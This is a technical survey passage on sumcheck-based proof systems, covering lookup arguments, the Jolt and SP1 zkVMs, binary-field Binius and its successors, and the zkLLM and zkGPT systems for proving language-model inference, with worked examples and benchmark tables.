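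The prover doesn't need to commit to anything in the middle of the tree. In Ulrich Haböck's original fraction-based argument (2022), the prover also committed to helper columns of fractions, which are large field elements. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) reduced the extra commitments to a single column, the multiplicities, even if many columns of data use the same table. The proof is longer, however, because a list of a million fractions takes 20 layers. Dore's *TaSSLE* combines the two ideas by splitting large tables as Lasso does and checking the small ones with a recent lookup argument that keeps commitment work low.

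### Jolt: a processor as one table

The prover of a zkVM runs the compiled program and shows that, at every step, the processor fetched the right instruction, read the right registers, computed the right result and stored it in the right place. Proving that the result was right used to require a hand-made circuit for each type of instruction. *Jolt* ("just one lookup table"), by Arun, Setty and Thaler, replaced most of these circuits with lookups in a single table of more than $2^{128}$ entries, which depends only on the processor's instruction set. Jolt uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that many compilers support. A small set of constraints, proved with Spartan, ties the lookups to the rest of each step.

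Tables are also easier to audit than hand-made circuits. Kwan, Dao and Thaler used this advantage in *Verifying Jolt zkVM Lookup Semantics* to check the meaning of Jolt's tables by formal verification, in which a computer confirms a mathematical proof about the code.

Jolt's first versions used Lasso. Setty and Thaler's *Twist and Shout* (2025) then proposed two simpler protocols: Shout for tables that never change and Twist for memory that a program can write to.

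In Shout, the prover commits to the position of each lookup as a *one-hot* vector, which has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. In the 256-row AND table, 6 AND 13 is at position 6 × 16 + 13 = 109, counting from 0, so its vector has a 1 there and 255 zeros. Multiplying the vector by the table, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the looked-up value. With the vectors for all the lookups stacked into a matrix $M$ and the table written as $t$, the claim at a random point $r$ is

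$$\tilde a(r)=\sum_y \tilde M(r,y)\,\tilde t(y),$$

and the prover runs sumcheck on it directly. Lasso starts from the same equation but needs the counts and the long products to prove it. Shout needs neither.

A one-hot vector for the table of $2^{128}$ entries would be too long to write out, so the prover splits it into shorter ones. Position 109 in a table of 256 entries, for example, becomes two vectors of length 16, one with its 1 at position 6 and the other with its 1 at position 13. Multiplying every entry of the first by every entry of the second recovers the original 256-entry vector. A 128-bit position splits into 16 vectors of length 256. That makes 4,096 numbers per lookup, but all except 16 are zeros, which add almost no work to an elliptic-curve commitment. Further sumchecks link the short vectors to the long one and show that each short vector is one-hot.

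Shout's prover still uses the structure of the table to compute its messages quickly, as a16z crypto's *Twist and Shout* explains, but the protocol no longer splits the table. The verifier just evaluates each instruction's multilinear extension at a random point. For a 64-bit AND, the extension is a sum of 64 terms of the form $2^ix_iy_i$.

Twist extends the method to memory by recording changes. Suppose a register starts at 0, is set to 7 in cycle 2, and is set to 12 in cycle 5. The prover commits to the increments, 7 and 5. A read in cycle 8 must return the sum of all earlier increments to that register, which is 12, and sumcheck can prove this sum. The prover does not need to commit to the written values separately, because each is the old value plus the increment.

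### How fast Jolt is now

The switch to Twist and Shout in August 2025 made Jolt about six times as fast as a few months earlier, according to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*. In 2026, a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* announced a version of Jolt with a new polynomial commitment, Akita. Akita's security rests on problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers expect to remain hard for quantum computers. The developers report the following speeds, in processor cycles proved per second:

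| Version | Hardware | Cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves, August 2025 | 32-core processor | over 1 million |
| Elliptic curves, August 2025 | MacBook processor | over 500,000 |
| Elliptic curves, 2026 | MacBook processor | over 1 million |
| Elliptic curves, 2026 | MacBook with its graphics chip | about 4 million |
| Lattices, 2026 | MacBook processor | over 2 million |
| Lattices, 2026 | MacBook with its graphics chip | over 10 million |

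Lattices help mostly by allowing smaller numbers. Akita works over a 128-bit field instead of a 256-bit one, which makes each multiplication several times faster.

At these speeds, proving a program of 100 million cycles takes up to 50 seconds on a laptop's processor and up to 10 with its graphics chip. The laptop would normally run the program in a fraction of a second. The prover needs about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, or 20 gigabytes for this program. a16z crypto puts the prover overhead at roughly 10,000 times the work of running the program. That looks low for the processor alone, since 12 cores at 4 gigahertz, proving 2 million cycles a second, would use about 24,000 of their own cycles for each cycle they prove.

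The fast lattice version produces proofs of under 100 kilobytes, compared with about 50 for the elliptic-curve version of 2025. It also lacks zero knowledge so far. According to a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha*, the project's manual, only the elliptic-curve version, still the default, can hide a program's inputs. The program itself is always public, so a company that wanted to keep a model's parameters secret would have to supply them as private input.

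### Speeding up the sumchecks

Since Jolt commits mostly to zeros and small numbers, commitments no longer dominate its running time. Dao and colleagues report that sumchecks take 65 to 70 per cent of the running time in the elliptic-curve version, for programs of a billion cycles. Their optimizations rely on some multiplications being much faster than others. On one core of an Apple M4 Max, multiplying two machine-sized integers takes 0.36 nanoseconds, multiplying a machine-sized integer by a 256-bit field element takes 4.65, and multiplying two field elements takes 10.5.

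The values in a running program fit into 64 bits, so the first sumcheck round can use small numbers. After that round, the prover receives a large random challenge $r$ and uses it to combine neighbouring entries in its tables. The entries 3 and 5, for example, become $3+2r$. Every multiplication from then on is slow, which matters because the second round accounts for a quarter of the total work and the third for an eighth.

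The *small-value* method leaves $r$ as a symbol for as long as it can. If the corresponding entries in a second table are 2 and 7, the product is

$$(3+2r)(2+5r)=6+19r+10r^2.$$

The coefficients are small integers. The prover adds them up across hundreds of millions of such products and substitutes the value of $r$ once, at the end. Dao and colleagues postpone several challenges in this way, but they store the polynomial's values at a few points instead of its coefficients. With a product of $d$ tables and $v$ postponed challenges, the prover keeps $(d+1)^v$ running totals, so it returns to the ordinary method after a few rounds.

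How much this helps depends on the field. Bagad, Domb and Thaler, in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, tested earlier versions on 31-bit numbers, with challenges from a field whose elements are four times as long. The older algorithms were still faster, because avoiding large multiplications saved less time than the many extra small ones took.

The eq polynomial, which appears in most of these sumchecks, has large values for every row at a random point, so multiplying by them would lose the benefit of small data. But eq is a product with one factor per variable. In each round, the factors for earlier variables are constant and the factor for the current variable is a linear polynomial, so the prover can move both outside the sum. The factors for later variables remain as weights. For a sum over 30 variables, a full table of weights would hold about a billion large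 numbers. The prover instead keeps two tables of about 32,000 entries, each covering half of the variables. It applies the weights from one table within each block of rows and the weights from the other to the block totals.

Dao and colleagues also postpone the reduction modulo the prime, which takes more than half the time of a large multiplication. In a long sum, the prover can reduce once at the end instead of after every term. For Shout, whose sumchecks multiply up to 32 polynomials, they arrange the multiplications in a tree, which cuts the number of large multiplications per term from 992 to 190.

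In tests on the Spartan part of Jolt, the best combination ran 10.9 times as fast as a version with none of these improvements. It included a technique by Angus Gruen that merges several early rounds into one round with a higher-degree polynomial. One of Shout's main sumchecks had a speedup of 1.7 to 2.2 times. These figures don't apply to Jolt as a whole, because even eliminating the sumchecks altogether would make the prover only about three times as fast.

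### From Jolt to other zkVMs

Other zkVMs have adopted sumcheck without Jolt's giant table. The clearest example is Succinct's SP1 Hypercube, which also uses the zerocheck. It cuts a long computation into pieces called shards, proves each one, and uses recursion to compress the proofs into one. Within a shard, different tables handle different parts of the processor's work, and Succinct uses LogUp-GKR to show that they agree. If one table needs the result of 6 AND 13, the prover packs the row (6, 13, 4) into one number using a random multiplier. The prover then uses the fractions to show that this number occurs the right number of times in the table responsible for ANDs.

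Succinct's test case is Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. When Hypercube launched in May 2025, Succinct reported that it proved 93 per cent of blocks within that time. Succinct also reported that it was up to five times as fast as its univariate predecessor, SP1 Turbo, for heavy computation and up to twice as fast for Ethereum blocks. By November, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*, Hypercube proved 99.7 per cent of a random sample of 954 blocks within 12 seconds, using 16 Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards. Six months earlier, proving blocks that quickly had taken about 200 cards. Sumcheck cannot explain that drop, because Hypercube already used it in May. Succinct credits work on the constraints, the graphics-card code, the program that executes the blocks and the coordination of the cluster.

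Hypercube went into commercial service in February 2026. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* reports that the company worked with Nethermind Security and the Ethereum Foundation to formally verify the constraints for all 62 RISC-V instructions Hypercube supports.

OpenVM, a zkVM from Axiom, made a similar change with version 2.0 in 2026. An audit by zkSecurity describes its new proof system as a GKR-based version of LogUp followed by a sumcheck for all the constraints. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that a preview of version 2.1 proved 99 per cent of 7,200 Ethereum blocks within 9.7 seconds on four RTX 5090 cards, half as many cards as version 2.0 needed. Here too, the latest gain came largely from executing the program faster before proving it, rather than from the proof system itself.

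The faster sumcheck algorithms are spreading independently of Jolt. LambdaClass' *Speeding up sumcheck for Ethereum's Lean zkVM* describes implementing the small-value method for a project that uses a hash-based commitment instead of Jolt's elliptic curves.

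## Binius and the move to small fields

Jolt stores small numbers in a large field. The mismatch is worse for hash functions, because most of their values are single bits. Keccak, the hash function that Ethereum uses, scrambles a block of 1,600 bits in 24 rounds of XORs, ANDs and reorderings, which together make up one *permutation*. Posen points out in *a Hardware-Optimized SNARK* that the open-source proof library Plonky3 gives each round a row with 2,328 columns for single bits and 404 for 16-bit numbers. Every column holds full field elements, so one bit takes up a 32-bit word, or 256 bits in a system based on elliptic curves.

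Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen call this waste *embedding overhead*. In 2023, at the hardware company Ulvetanna (later Irreducible), they released Binius, a proof system that uses only one bit to represent each bit of data.

### Committing to a million bits

| Representation of each bit | Data | Data after encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit field element | 32 MB | 64 MB |
| 31-bit field element in a 32-bit word | 4 MB | 8 MB |
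| 1-bit field element | 0.125 MB | 0.25 MB |

The last column matters for hash-based commitments because the prover typically doubles the data with an error-correcting code and then hashes all of it. Using one-bit elements instead of 31-bit ones cuts that work by a factor of about 32.

With elliptic curves, the prover adds points on the curve instead. The usual batching method takes roughly one addition for each value of up to about 20 bits, according to a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments*. A million one-bit values can therefore take as long as a million 20-bit values.

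Ulvetanna's *Binary Tower Efficiency* gives measured times, in seconds, for committing to $2^{28}$ values on one thread of an Intel i9 laptop processor. FRI is the most widely used hash-based scheme.

| Commitment | 1-bit values | 8-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit field | 85 | 119 | 287 | 606 |
| FRI, 64-bit field | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Binius | 0.59 | 5.2 | 29 | 59 |

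For a million bits, this is about 0.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds and 2 milliseconds. Binius is 50 times as fast as FRI on single bits, but it has no advantage at 32 bits and takes twice as long at 64 bits.

### Fields made of bits

The smallest field contains only 0 and 1. Its addition is XOR, because 1 + 1 = 0, and its multiplication is AND. An XOR gate is therefore an addition, which takes almost no work to prove. In a field of odd prime size, the XOR of two bits $a$ and $b$ is $a+b-2ab$, which includes a multiplication.

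Two elements are far too few for random challenges. The polynomials $t$ and $t^2$, for example, agree at both 0 and 1, so a verifier limited to those challenges could not tell them apart. Binius therefore builds a *binary tower*, a sequence of fields in which each element is a pair of elements from the previous field. An element of the four-element field is a pair of bits, written $a+bX$, with the rule $X^2=X+1$, so $X(X+1)=X^2+X=1$. Pairs of these elements form a field of 4-bit elements, and seven doublings from a single bit give 128-bit elements.

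A small element padded with zeros is the same element in every larger field of the tower, so the prover never has to convert it. The prover can treat a 128-bit string as 128 bits, 16 bytes or one 128-bit element. Multiplying a 128-bit element by a byte takes 16 byte multiplications, far fewer than multiplying two 128-bit elements requires.

The data stays in the small field, while the challenges come from the large one. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 at positions 00, 01, 10, 11 have the multilinear extension $1+x_2+x_1x_2$. Its value at the point $(X,X+1)$ is $X+1$, which is not a bit. Because the challenges have 128 bits, the soundness error is as small as it would be in a prime field of that size.

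Keeping the challenges small and repeating the protocol would be dangerous, because under the Fiat-Shamir transform a cheating prover can attack sequential repetitions one at a time. Breaking four repetitions with 31-bit challenges would take at most about $4\times2^{31}$ attempts, not $2^{124}$. Parallel repetition also adds much less security than expected. Bagad and colleagues warn that projects have released code vulnerable to this attack.

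Sumcheck suits small fields because it sums over inputs made of 0s and 1s, which exist in every field. A Plonk-style prover needs a different field element for every row, so a table with a million rows does not fit in a field with two elements, or even one with 65,536. A sumcheck prover also doesn't need quotients, so it can commit to the original bits alone.

The Binius prover still has to compute with large elements after the first challenge. In the first version of Binius, sumchecks rather than commitments took most of the proving time for Keccak. The small-value methods developed for Jolt should help more here than with 31-bit numbers, because multiplying by a bit takes almost no work. Bagad and colleagues estimate savings of several orders of magnitude in the best case. They also describe a method by Dao and Thaler that uses the tower to build the table of eq values with 128 times fewer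 large multiplications.

### From a table to one hash

The commitment scheme in current versions of Binius builds on BaseFold, which Zeilberger, Chen and Fisch, in *Basefold*, obtained by running a hash-based test and a sumcheck side by side. A small example modulo 17 shows how it works. The prover wants to commit to

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3+4x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2.$$

It first reuses the four coefficients in a polynomial with one variable, $P(X)=3+4X+X^2+2X^3$, and evaluates this at eight points.

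| $X$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(X)$ | 10 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 11 | 14 |

This is a *Reed-Solomon code*. Two different cubics agree at no more than three points, so changing even one coefficient changes at least five of the eight values.

The prover then hashes each value, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains. That hash is the commitment, and the structure is a *Merkle tree*. To reveal one value, the prover sends it with the three neighbouring hashes the verifier needs to recompute the commitment.

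The next step is *folding*. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 5, and the prover uses it to combine neighbouring coefficients modulo 17: 3 + 5 × 4 = 6 and 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. The prover then commits to the values of the shorter polynomial, $6+11Y$, at the squares of the original points. Folding again with a second challenge, 3, gives the constant 6 + 3 × 11 = 5. This equals $f(5,3)$ because each fold fixes one variable of $f$ at the challenge.

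To check the first fold, the verifier can open the values at 2 and −2, which are 14 and 0. The folded value at $2^2=4$ should be

$$\frac{14+0}{2}+5\cdot\frac{14-0}{2\cdot2}=7+5\cdot12=16,$$

and $6+11\cdot4$ is indeed 16 modulo 17. If the prover had committed to values far from any valid codeword, or folded them wrongly, many positions would fail such a check. Real verifiers test dozens or hundreds of random positions.

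The verifier usually needs $f$ at a particular point left over from the main proof, say (2, 4), where the prover claims the value 14. The prover may know this point in advance, whereas folding challenges have to be unpredictable. BaseFold therefore runs a sumcheck on

$$f(2,4)=\sum_b f(b)\,\mathrm{eq}\big((2,4),b\big)$$

with the same challenges, 5 and 3. The sumcheck ends with the claim that $f(5,3)$ times $\mathrm{eq}((2,4),(5,3))$ is 2. The verifier computes the eq value, 14, and takes $f(5,3)=5$ from the folding. Since 14 × 5 is 2 modulo 17, it accepts.

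Binary fields need a different way of folding because $-x$ and $x$ are the same element. In *Polylogarithmic Proofs for Multilinears over Binary Towers*, Diamond and Posen replace squaring with maps such as $X^2+X$, which sends $x$ and $x+1$ to the same value. They choose the maps and the encoding so that folding still ends in a value of the multilinear polynomial. This scheme, known as FRI-Binius, packs many bits into each large element before encoding. With 128 bits per element, $2^{20}$ bits become 8,192 elements. A further protocol, called *ring-switching* in its later form, reduces a claim about the bits to one about the packed elements.

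The encoding brings back a kind of Fourier transform, though on compact data. FRI-Binius avoids the quotient that most earlier uses of FRI required and that would have reintroduced the embedding overhead. It also shortens the proofs, which in the original Binius grew with the square root of the amount of data. Diamond and Posen report a tenfold reduction for very large tables.

*WHIR* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, 2024) is a later scheme along the same lines, for fields that allow folding by squaring. It builds the sumcheck claim into the definition of the code and reduces the number of positions the verifier has to test. For a polynomial with about four million coefficients, at 100-bit security, the reported figures are 1.2 seconds to commit and open, a 63-kilobyte proof and 0.36 milliseconds to verify it. The most efficient settings rely on a conjecture about Reed-Solomon codes, though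 the scheme also has slower settings that do not.

Curve-based proofs are still much shorter, as with HyperPlonk. In return, hash-based schemes should withstand quantum computers and let the prover avoid 256-bit arithmetic.

### Hash functions as the test case

Posen tested an early version of Binius against two other systems on proving a batch of Keccak permutations, using a rented Google server with 11 cores.

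| System | Field | Permutations | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halo2 | 256-bit prime | 3,493 | 261 s | 40 KB | 49 ms |
| Plonky3 | 31-bit prime | 4,096 | 16.2 s | 1,790 KB | 262 ms |
| Binius | binary tower | 4,096 | 8.1 s | 4,737 KB | 74 ms |

Per permutation, Plonky3 was about 19 times as fast as halo2, while Binius was only twice as fast as Plonky3. The systems differ in more than their fields, but the smaller speedup from Plonky3 to Binius is consistent with the finding that sumchecks had become the bottleneck. Much of the possible speedup from working with bits did not yet show up in total proving time.

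The successor, Irreducible's *Binius64*, works on 64-bit words, the standard word size of modern processors. One constraint covers the AND of two whole words, and a reference to a word can include a shift, so the system needs 64 times fewer constraints than one that treats every bit separately. Integer multiplication has its own constraint. Dao and colleagues classify Binius64 as a variant of Spartan with a Binius commitment. In a sample run on an unnamed machine, Binius64 took 0.13 seconds to prove the SHA-512 hash of a 64-kilobyte message, using about a million AND constraints.

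Flock, released in June 2026, gives up general programs to go faster. It proves many runs of the same fixed circuit of ANDs and XORs, which removes the need for the wiring and memory checks of other systems. A zerocheck covers the ANDs, and a second sumcheck, the *lincheck*, covers the XORs and other linear relations. Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026), in *Flock*, developed the optimised code together with AI coding agents. On one core of an Apple M4 Max, they report these speeds:

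| Hash function | Proved per second | Prover overhead |
|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,000 | below 250 |
| SHA-256 | 42,000 | about 170 |
| Keccak | 30,000 | about 245 |

The overheads for SHA-256 and Keccak come from a blog post by Rothblum, which compares proving with ordinary hashing code that computed one hash at a time and did not use Apple's special instructions for these two functions. Flock's figures imply that this code hashed about 460 megabytes of SHA-256 input per second, whereas Ulvetanna measured about 1,800 MB per second in its processor benchmarks. Compared with hashing at that speed, the overhead would be closer to 700 than 170.

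Even an overhead of 700 is far below the figure of around 10,000 that a16z crypto gives for Jolt, though Jolt can run any program. Rothblum calls Flock a research prototype that is not ready for production, and says Succinct is exploring how to use its ideas in SP1.

With ten cores, Flock proves over 660,000 BLAKE3 hashes per second, and on SHA-256 it is more than nine times as fast as Binius64. Its lead was undisputed for about six weeks, until *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reported 872,000 BLAKE3 hashes, 401,000 SHA-256 hashes and 287,000 Keccak permutations per second on the 12 performance cores of an M4 Max. Per core, the BLAKE3 rate is about 10 per cent above Flock's, but Flock needs 5.3 times as much memory as BinarySpartan to reach its best speed on Keccak. BinarySpartan is built from Spartan, ring-switching and known sumcheck optimisations, so the speed does not depend on one unusual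 design.

### Where 31-bit primes win

Many other systems, including Plonky3, use prime fields of about 31 bits. The product of two elements fits in a 64-bit word, and ordinary processors and graphics cards multiply integers quickly. Challenges come from an extension field whose elements have four times as many bits. Bagad and colleagues estimate that multiplying two of those takes 9 to 16 times as long as multiplying two 31-bit numbers.

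Which field has faster arithmetic depends on the hardware. On an Intel server core, Posen measured 53 million multiplications per second in such an extension field and 70 million in the 128-bit binary tower. A different representation of the 128-bit binary field reached 613 million, because processors have instructions for it that are used in encryption. On reprogrammable chips, a multiplier took 4,894 logic gates for 32-bit binary elements and 12,306 for a 31-bit prime field, because binary multiplication has no carries.

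Arithmetic without carries is a disadvantage when the computation uses ordinary integers. Multiplying 3 by 3 without carries gives 5, because binary 11 XOR 110 is 101. To prove that 3 × 3 = 9, a binary circuit has to reproduce the carries with extra ANDs. Schoolbook multiplication of two 8-bit integers uses 64 ANDs to form the partial products, before adding them up. In a 31-bit prime field, the same calculation takes one multiplication, and the result equals the ordinary integer product as long as that product is below the modulus.

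Binary fields therefore suit hashing, while prime fields suit neural networks, because these consist mostly of integer multiplications and additions once their numbers have been rounded. A sum of 4,096 products of signed 8-bit numbers is at most about 67 million in size, so it fits easily into 31 bits and the sumcheck for matrix multiplication applies directly, although larger numbers can wrap around the modulus. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a schoolbook binary circuit would instead have to include each of the 69 billion multiplications, with more than four trillion ANDs for the partial products alone.

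## zkLLM and zkGPT: the first sumcheck proofs of language models

In 2021, zkCNN combined GKR with a new sumcheck for convolutions to prove the outputs of image classifiers. According to *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), zkCNN took less than two minutes for a network the size of VGG16, which has about 15 million parameters. zkLLM handles language models nearly a thousand times as large, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls it a milestone for that reason. zkGPT followed a year after zkLLM and proves a much smaller model on an ordinary processor.

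### From a transformer layer to sumchecks

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through dozens of layers with the same structure.

The first half of a layer is *attention*. Three weight matrices turn the token vectors into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and the layer computes

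$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each token is to each other token. Softmax turns every row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the last product uses those weights to average the values. In the second half, the layer multiplies each vector by a large matrix, applies an *activation function* to the results, and multiplies by another large matrix. A normalization step before each half keeps the numbers in a stable range.

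The matrix products are the easy part to prove. The identity behind their sumcheck follows from the definition of $C=AB$, which is $C(i,j)=\sum_k A(i,k)B(k,j)$. Multiplying both sides by $\mathrm{eq}(r,i)\,\mathrm{eq}(s,j)$ and adding over all $i$ and $j$ gives

$$\tilde C(r,s)=\sum_k\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{eq}(r,i)A(i,k)\Big)\Big(\sum_j \mathrm{eq}(s,j)B(k,j)\Big)=\sum_k\tilde A(r,k)\,\tilde B(k,s).$$

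For $n \times n$ matrices, if any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides agree at a random point with probability at most $2\log_2 n/|\mathbb F|$.

Take these matrices modulo 101:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $r=2$, the eq weights for the two rows are −1 and 2, which combine the rows of $A$ into (5, 6). At $s=3$, the weights are −2 and 3, which combine the columns of $B$ into (8, 10). The sum over $k$ is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, and applying the same weights to $C$ also gives 100. If the prover had written 51 in the last entry of $C$, the result for $C$ would have been 106, or 5 modulo 101.

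The sumcheck has one round, in which the prover sends $(5+t)(8+2t)=40+18t+2t^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which sum to 100. With the challenge 4, the claim becomes 9 × 16, where 9 is a value of $\tilde A$ and 16 a value of $\tilde B$.

With $n=4{,}096$, combining the rows of $A$, combining the columns of $B$ and evaluating $\tilde C$ each take $n^2$, or about 17 million, multiplications. The sumcheck then runs on two vectors of 4,096 numbers, which adds almost nothing. The total is about 50 million multiplications, roughly 1,400 times fewer than the schoolbook product takes. The time falls by a smaller factor, because the proof multiplies large field elements while a graphics chip multiplies numbers of 8 or 16 bits.

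As in GKR, the proof works backwards from a layer's output. For each matrix product, sumcheck reduces a claim about the result to one claim about the weights and one about the incoming token vectors. The prover proves the claim about the weights by opening the commitment to them, and the claim about the token vectors becomes the starting claim for the preceding step of the model's computation.

### The steps that are not multiplication

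Even the matrix products require rounding, which field arithmetic cannot handle. zkLLM represents a real number as an integer by multiplying it by $2^{16}$ and rounding, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. The product of two such integers carries a factor of $2^{32}$, so it must be divided by $2^{16}$ and rounded before the next step. Field arithmetic also cannot handle the activation function, the square root in the normalization or the exponentials in softmax.

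Earlier sumcheck systems broke the numbers into bits for these steps. Lookups avoid that, but rescaling a 32-bit number with one table would take about four billion entries. Sun and colleagues instead have the prover supply the rounded result $Z'$ and the remainder $R$, and show that

$$Z=65{,}536\,Z'+R.$$

Two lookups, each in a table of 65,536 entries, show that $Z'$ and $R$ are in the right ranges. The table for $Z'$ can also hold the values of the activation function, so one lookup covers both operations.

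zkLLM's lookup argument, *tlookup*, uses the same identity between sums of fractions as LogUp-GKR. The prover commits to two columns of fractions, one for the lookups and one for the table, instead of adding the fractions in a GKR tree. A single sumcheck then shows that the two columns have the same total and that each committed fraction is correct. A GPU can handle each fraction in its own thread, so tlookup suits the hardware that runs language models. However, committing to the fractions is slow, and LogUp-GKR avoids this step.

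### Softmax without division

Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole row of scores. A table for it would need one entry for every possible row. For 32 scores of 16 bits each, that is $2^{512}$ entries.

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax computes $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ and divides each by their sum, 11.11, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. zkLLM's attention protocol, *zkAttn*, avoids the division by having the prover first subtract the logarithm of 11.11, about 2.41, from every score. The exponentials of the shifted scores, −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, are the softmax weights. Proving the logarithm would be awkward, so the verifier instead checks only that the weights add up to about 1.

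To keep the exponential's table small, the prover splits each shifted score into digits and multiplies the results:

$$e^{-1.41}=e^{-1}\times e^{-0.41}\approx0.368\times0.664\approx0.244.$$

The exponential in softmax can be looked up in parts, for example with one table for the whole units of the input and another for the hundredths. In zkLLM the inputs to softmax are scaled by $2^{64}$, and the prover splits them into five 16-bit digits. Five tables of 65,536 entries then replace a single table of about $10^{24}$. The lowest three digits barely affect the exponential, so for those the prover only has to show that they are in range.

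Because of rounding, the weights in the example add up to 0.998 instead of exactly 1, so the verifier must allow some tolerance. This lets more than one answer pass. A prover that subtracted 2.40 instead of 2.41 would get weights that add up to 1.008, which is also within 1 per cent. zkLLM uses much finer steps and puts the total error of its attention output at about 1 per cent, comparable to the rounding in half-precision arithmetic. An error of this size is usually harmless, but it can change which token comes next when two candidates are almost tied. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, criticises both zkLLM and zkGPT for not fixing the exact integer function that the server computes.

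The other steps reuse these tools. The sigmoid function inside many activation functions is softmax applied to the pair $(z,0)$, so zkAttn can prove it too. Normalization divides by a standard deviation, so the prover scales the variance down with one lookup and reads the inverse square root of the result from a second table.

### Thirteen minutes for 2,048 tokens

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on two open model families, OPT and LLaMa-2, using one Nvidia A100 graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. The input was always 2,048 tokens of web text.

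| Model | One-off commitment | Proving | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 s | 74 s | 141 KB | 0.34 s |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 160 KB | 3.71 s |
| LLaMa-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 183 KB | 2.36 s |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 188 KB | 3.95 s |

For LLaMa-2-13B, the commitment to the weights is 11 megabytes. OPT-13B has 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as OPT-125M, but takes only ten times as long to prove, partly because larger tensors use more of the graphics card's capacity. The work on attention also depends more on the length of the text than on the size of the model. LLaMa-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each, so a text of 2,048 tokens produces 6.7 billion attention scores, about half the number of weights in the model.

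Converting the model to integers barely raised its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.520 to 6.528. zkLLM's speed is no longer impressive, since Solberg's Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, though on a newer card and without zero knowledge. Rivals who reran zkLLM have also published times that differ from the original ones. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, reports 388 seconds for LLaMa-2-7B.

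### zkGPT: fewer roundings and wider circuits

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is designed to produce proofs quickly without a graphics card. It proves inference for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, using GKR for the additions and multiplications and Lasso for the lookups.

The matrix products use the sumcheck above, with a faster step for combining rows and columns. The weights are 16-bit integers, so the prover can tabulate the multiples of each eq value in advance and then mostly add. The prover also skips the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768, these changes reduce the work from 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions to about 4.5 million additions. On one thread, the time for all the matrix products in GPT-2 fell from 9.8 seconds to 1.5.

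zkGPT's prover does not show how it carried out a division or a square root. It supplies the answer, which Qu and colleagues call *advice*, and proves that the answer lies in the right range. To show that 17/5 rounds to 3, it is enough to check that

$$5\,(2\times3-1)\le2\times17<5\,(2\times3+1),$$

that is, 25 ≤ 34 < 35. For the square root of 28, which rounds to 5, the check is that 4 × 28 lies between $9^2$ and $11^2$. Lasso proves the ranges, which can exceed $2^{32}$, and exponentials come from a single table. Softmax therefore keeps its division, and normalization takes one range check for the standard deviation and one for each output.

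These range checks account for much of the proving time, because every rounding needs one. *Constraint fusion* reduces their number by merging neighbouring steps and rounding only at the end. Suppose a model divides 10 by 4 and then by 2. Rounding after each step gives 3 and then 2, with two range checks. Dividing by 8 at once gives 1.25, which rounds to 1, with one check and a smaller error. The prover cannot always merge steps. For example, the input to the exponential table has to be an integer, so the rounding before it must stay. For one normalization, one attention step and one activation step in GPT-2, fusion reduces the number of roundings from about 289,000 to 154,000.

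*Circuit squeeze* addresses GKR's poor use of processors with many cores. GKR proves one layer at a time, and the Fiat-Shamir transform prevents the prover from starting the next sumcheck before it has finished the last. With many small layers, the threads spend much of their time waiting for one another. zkGPT's prover has already committed to the rounded result of every step as advice, so each step can take its inputs from the commitment, and the checks for all the steps can run in parallel in a wide, shallow circuit. For the matrix products, Qu and colleagues stack the matrices and prove many products with one sumcheck. The method gives up GKR's usual advantage of not committing to intermediate values, but the rounding checks need those commitments anyway.

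On a server with a 16-core Intel processor and 32 threads, the times in seconds were as follows.

| Part of the proof | Without fusion | Without squeeze | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to advice | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GKR sumchecks | 6.0 | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| Combining the claims | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Lookups | 22.4 | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| Total | 33.2 | 36.5 | 21.8 |

Even with fusion, lookups take more than half of the proving time. The proof is 101 kilobytes, and checking it takes 0.35 seconds. ZKML, an earlier system based on Plonk-style circuits, took more than an hour for the same model on the same number of threads. The published code, pps-lab's *zkGPT*, supports only GPT-2, and pps-lab recommends running it on a server with at least 200 gigabytes of memory.

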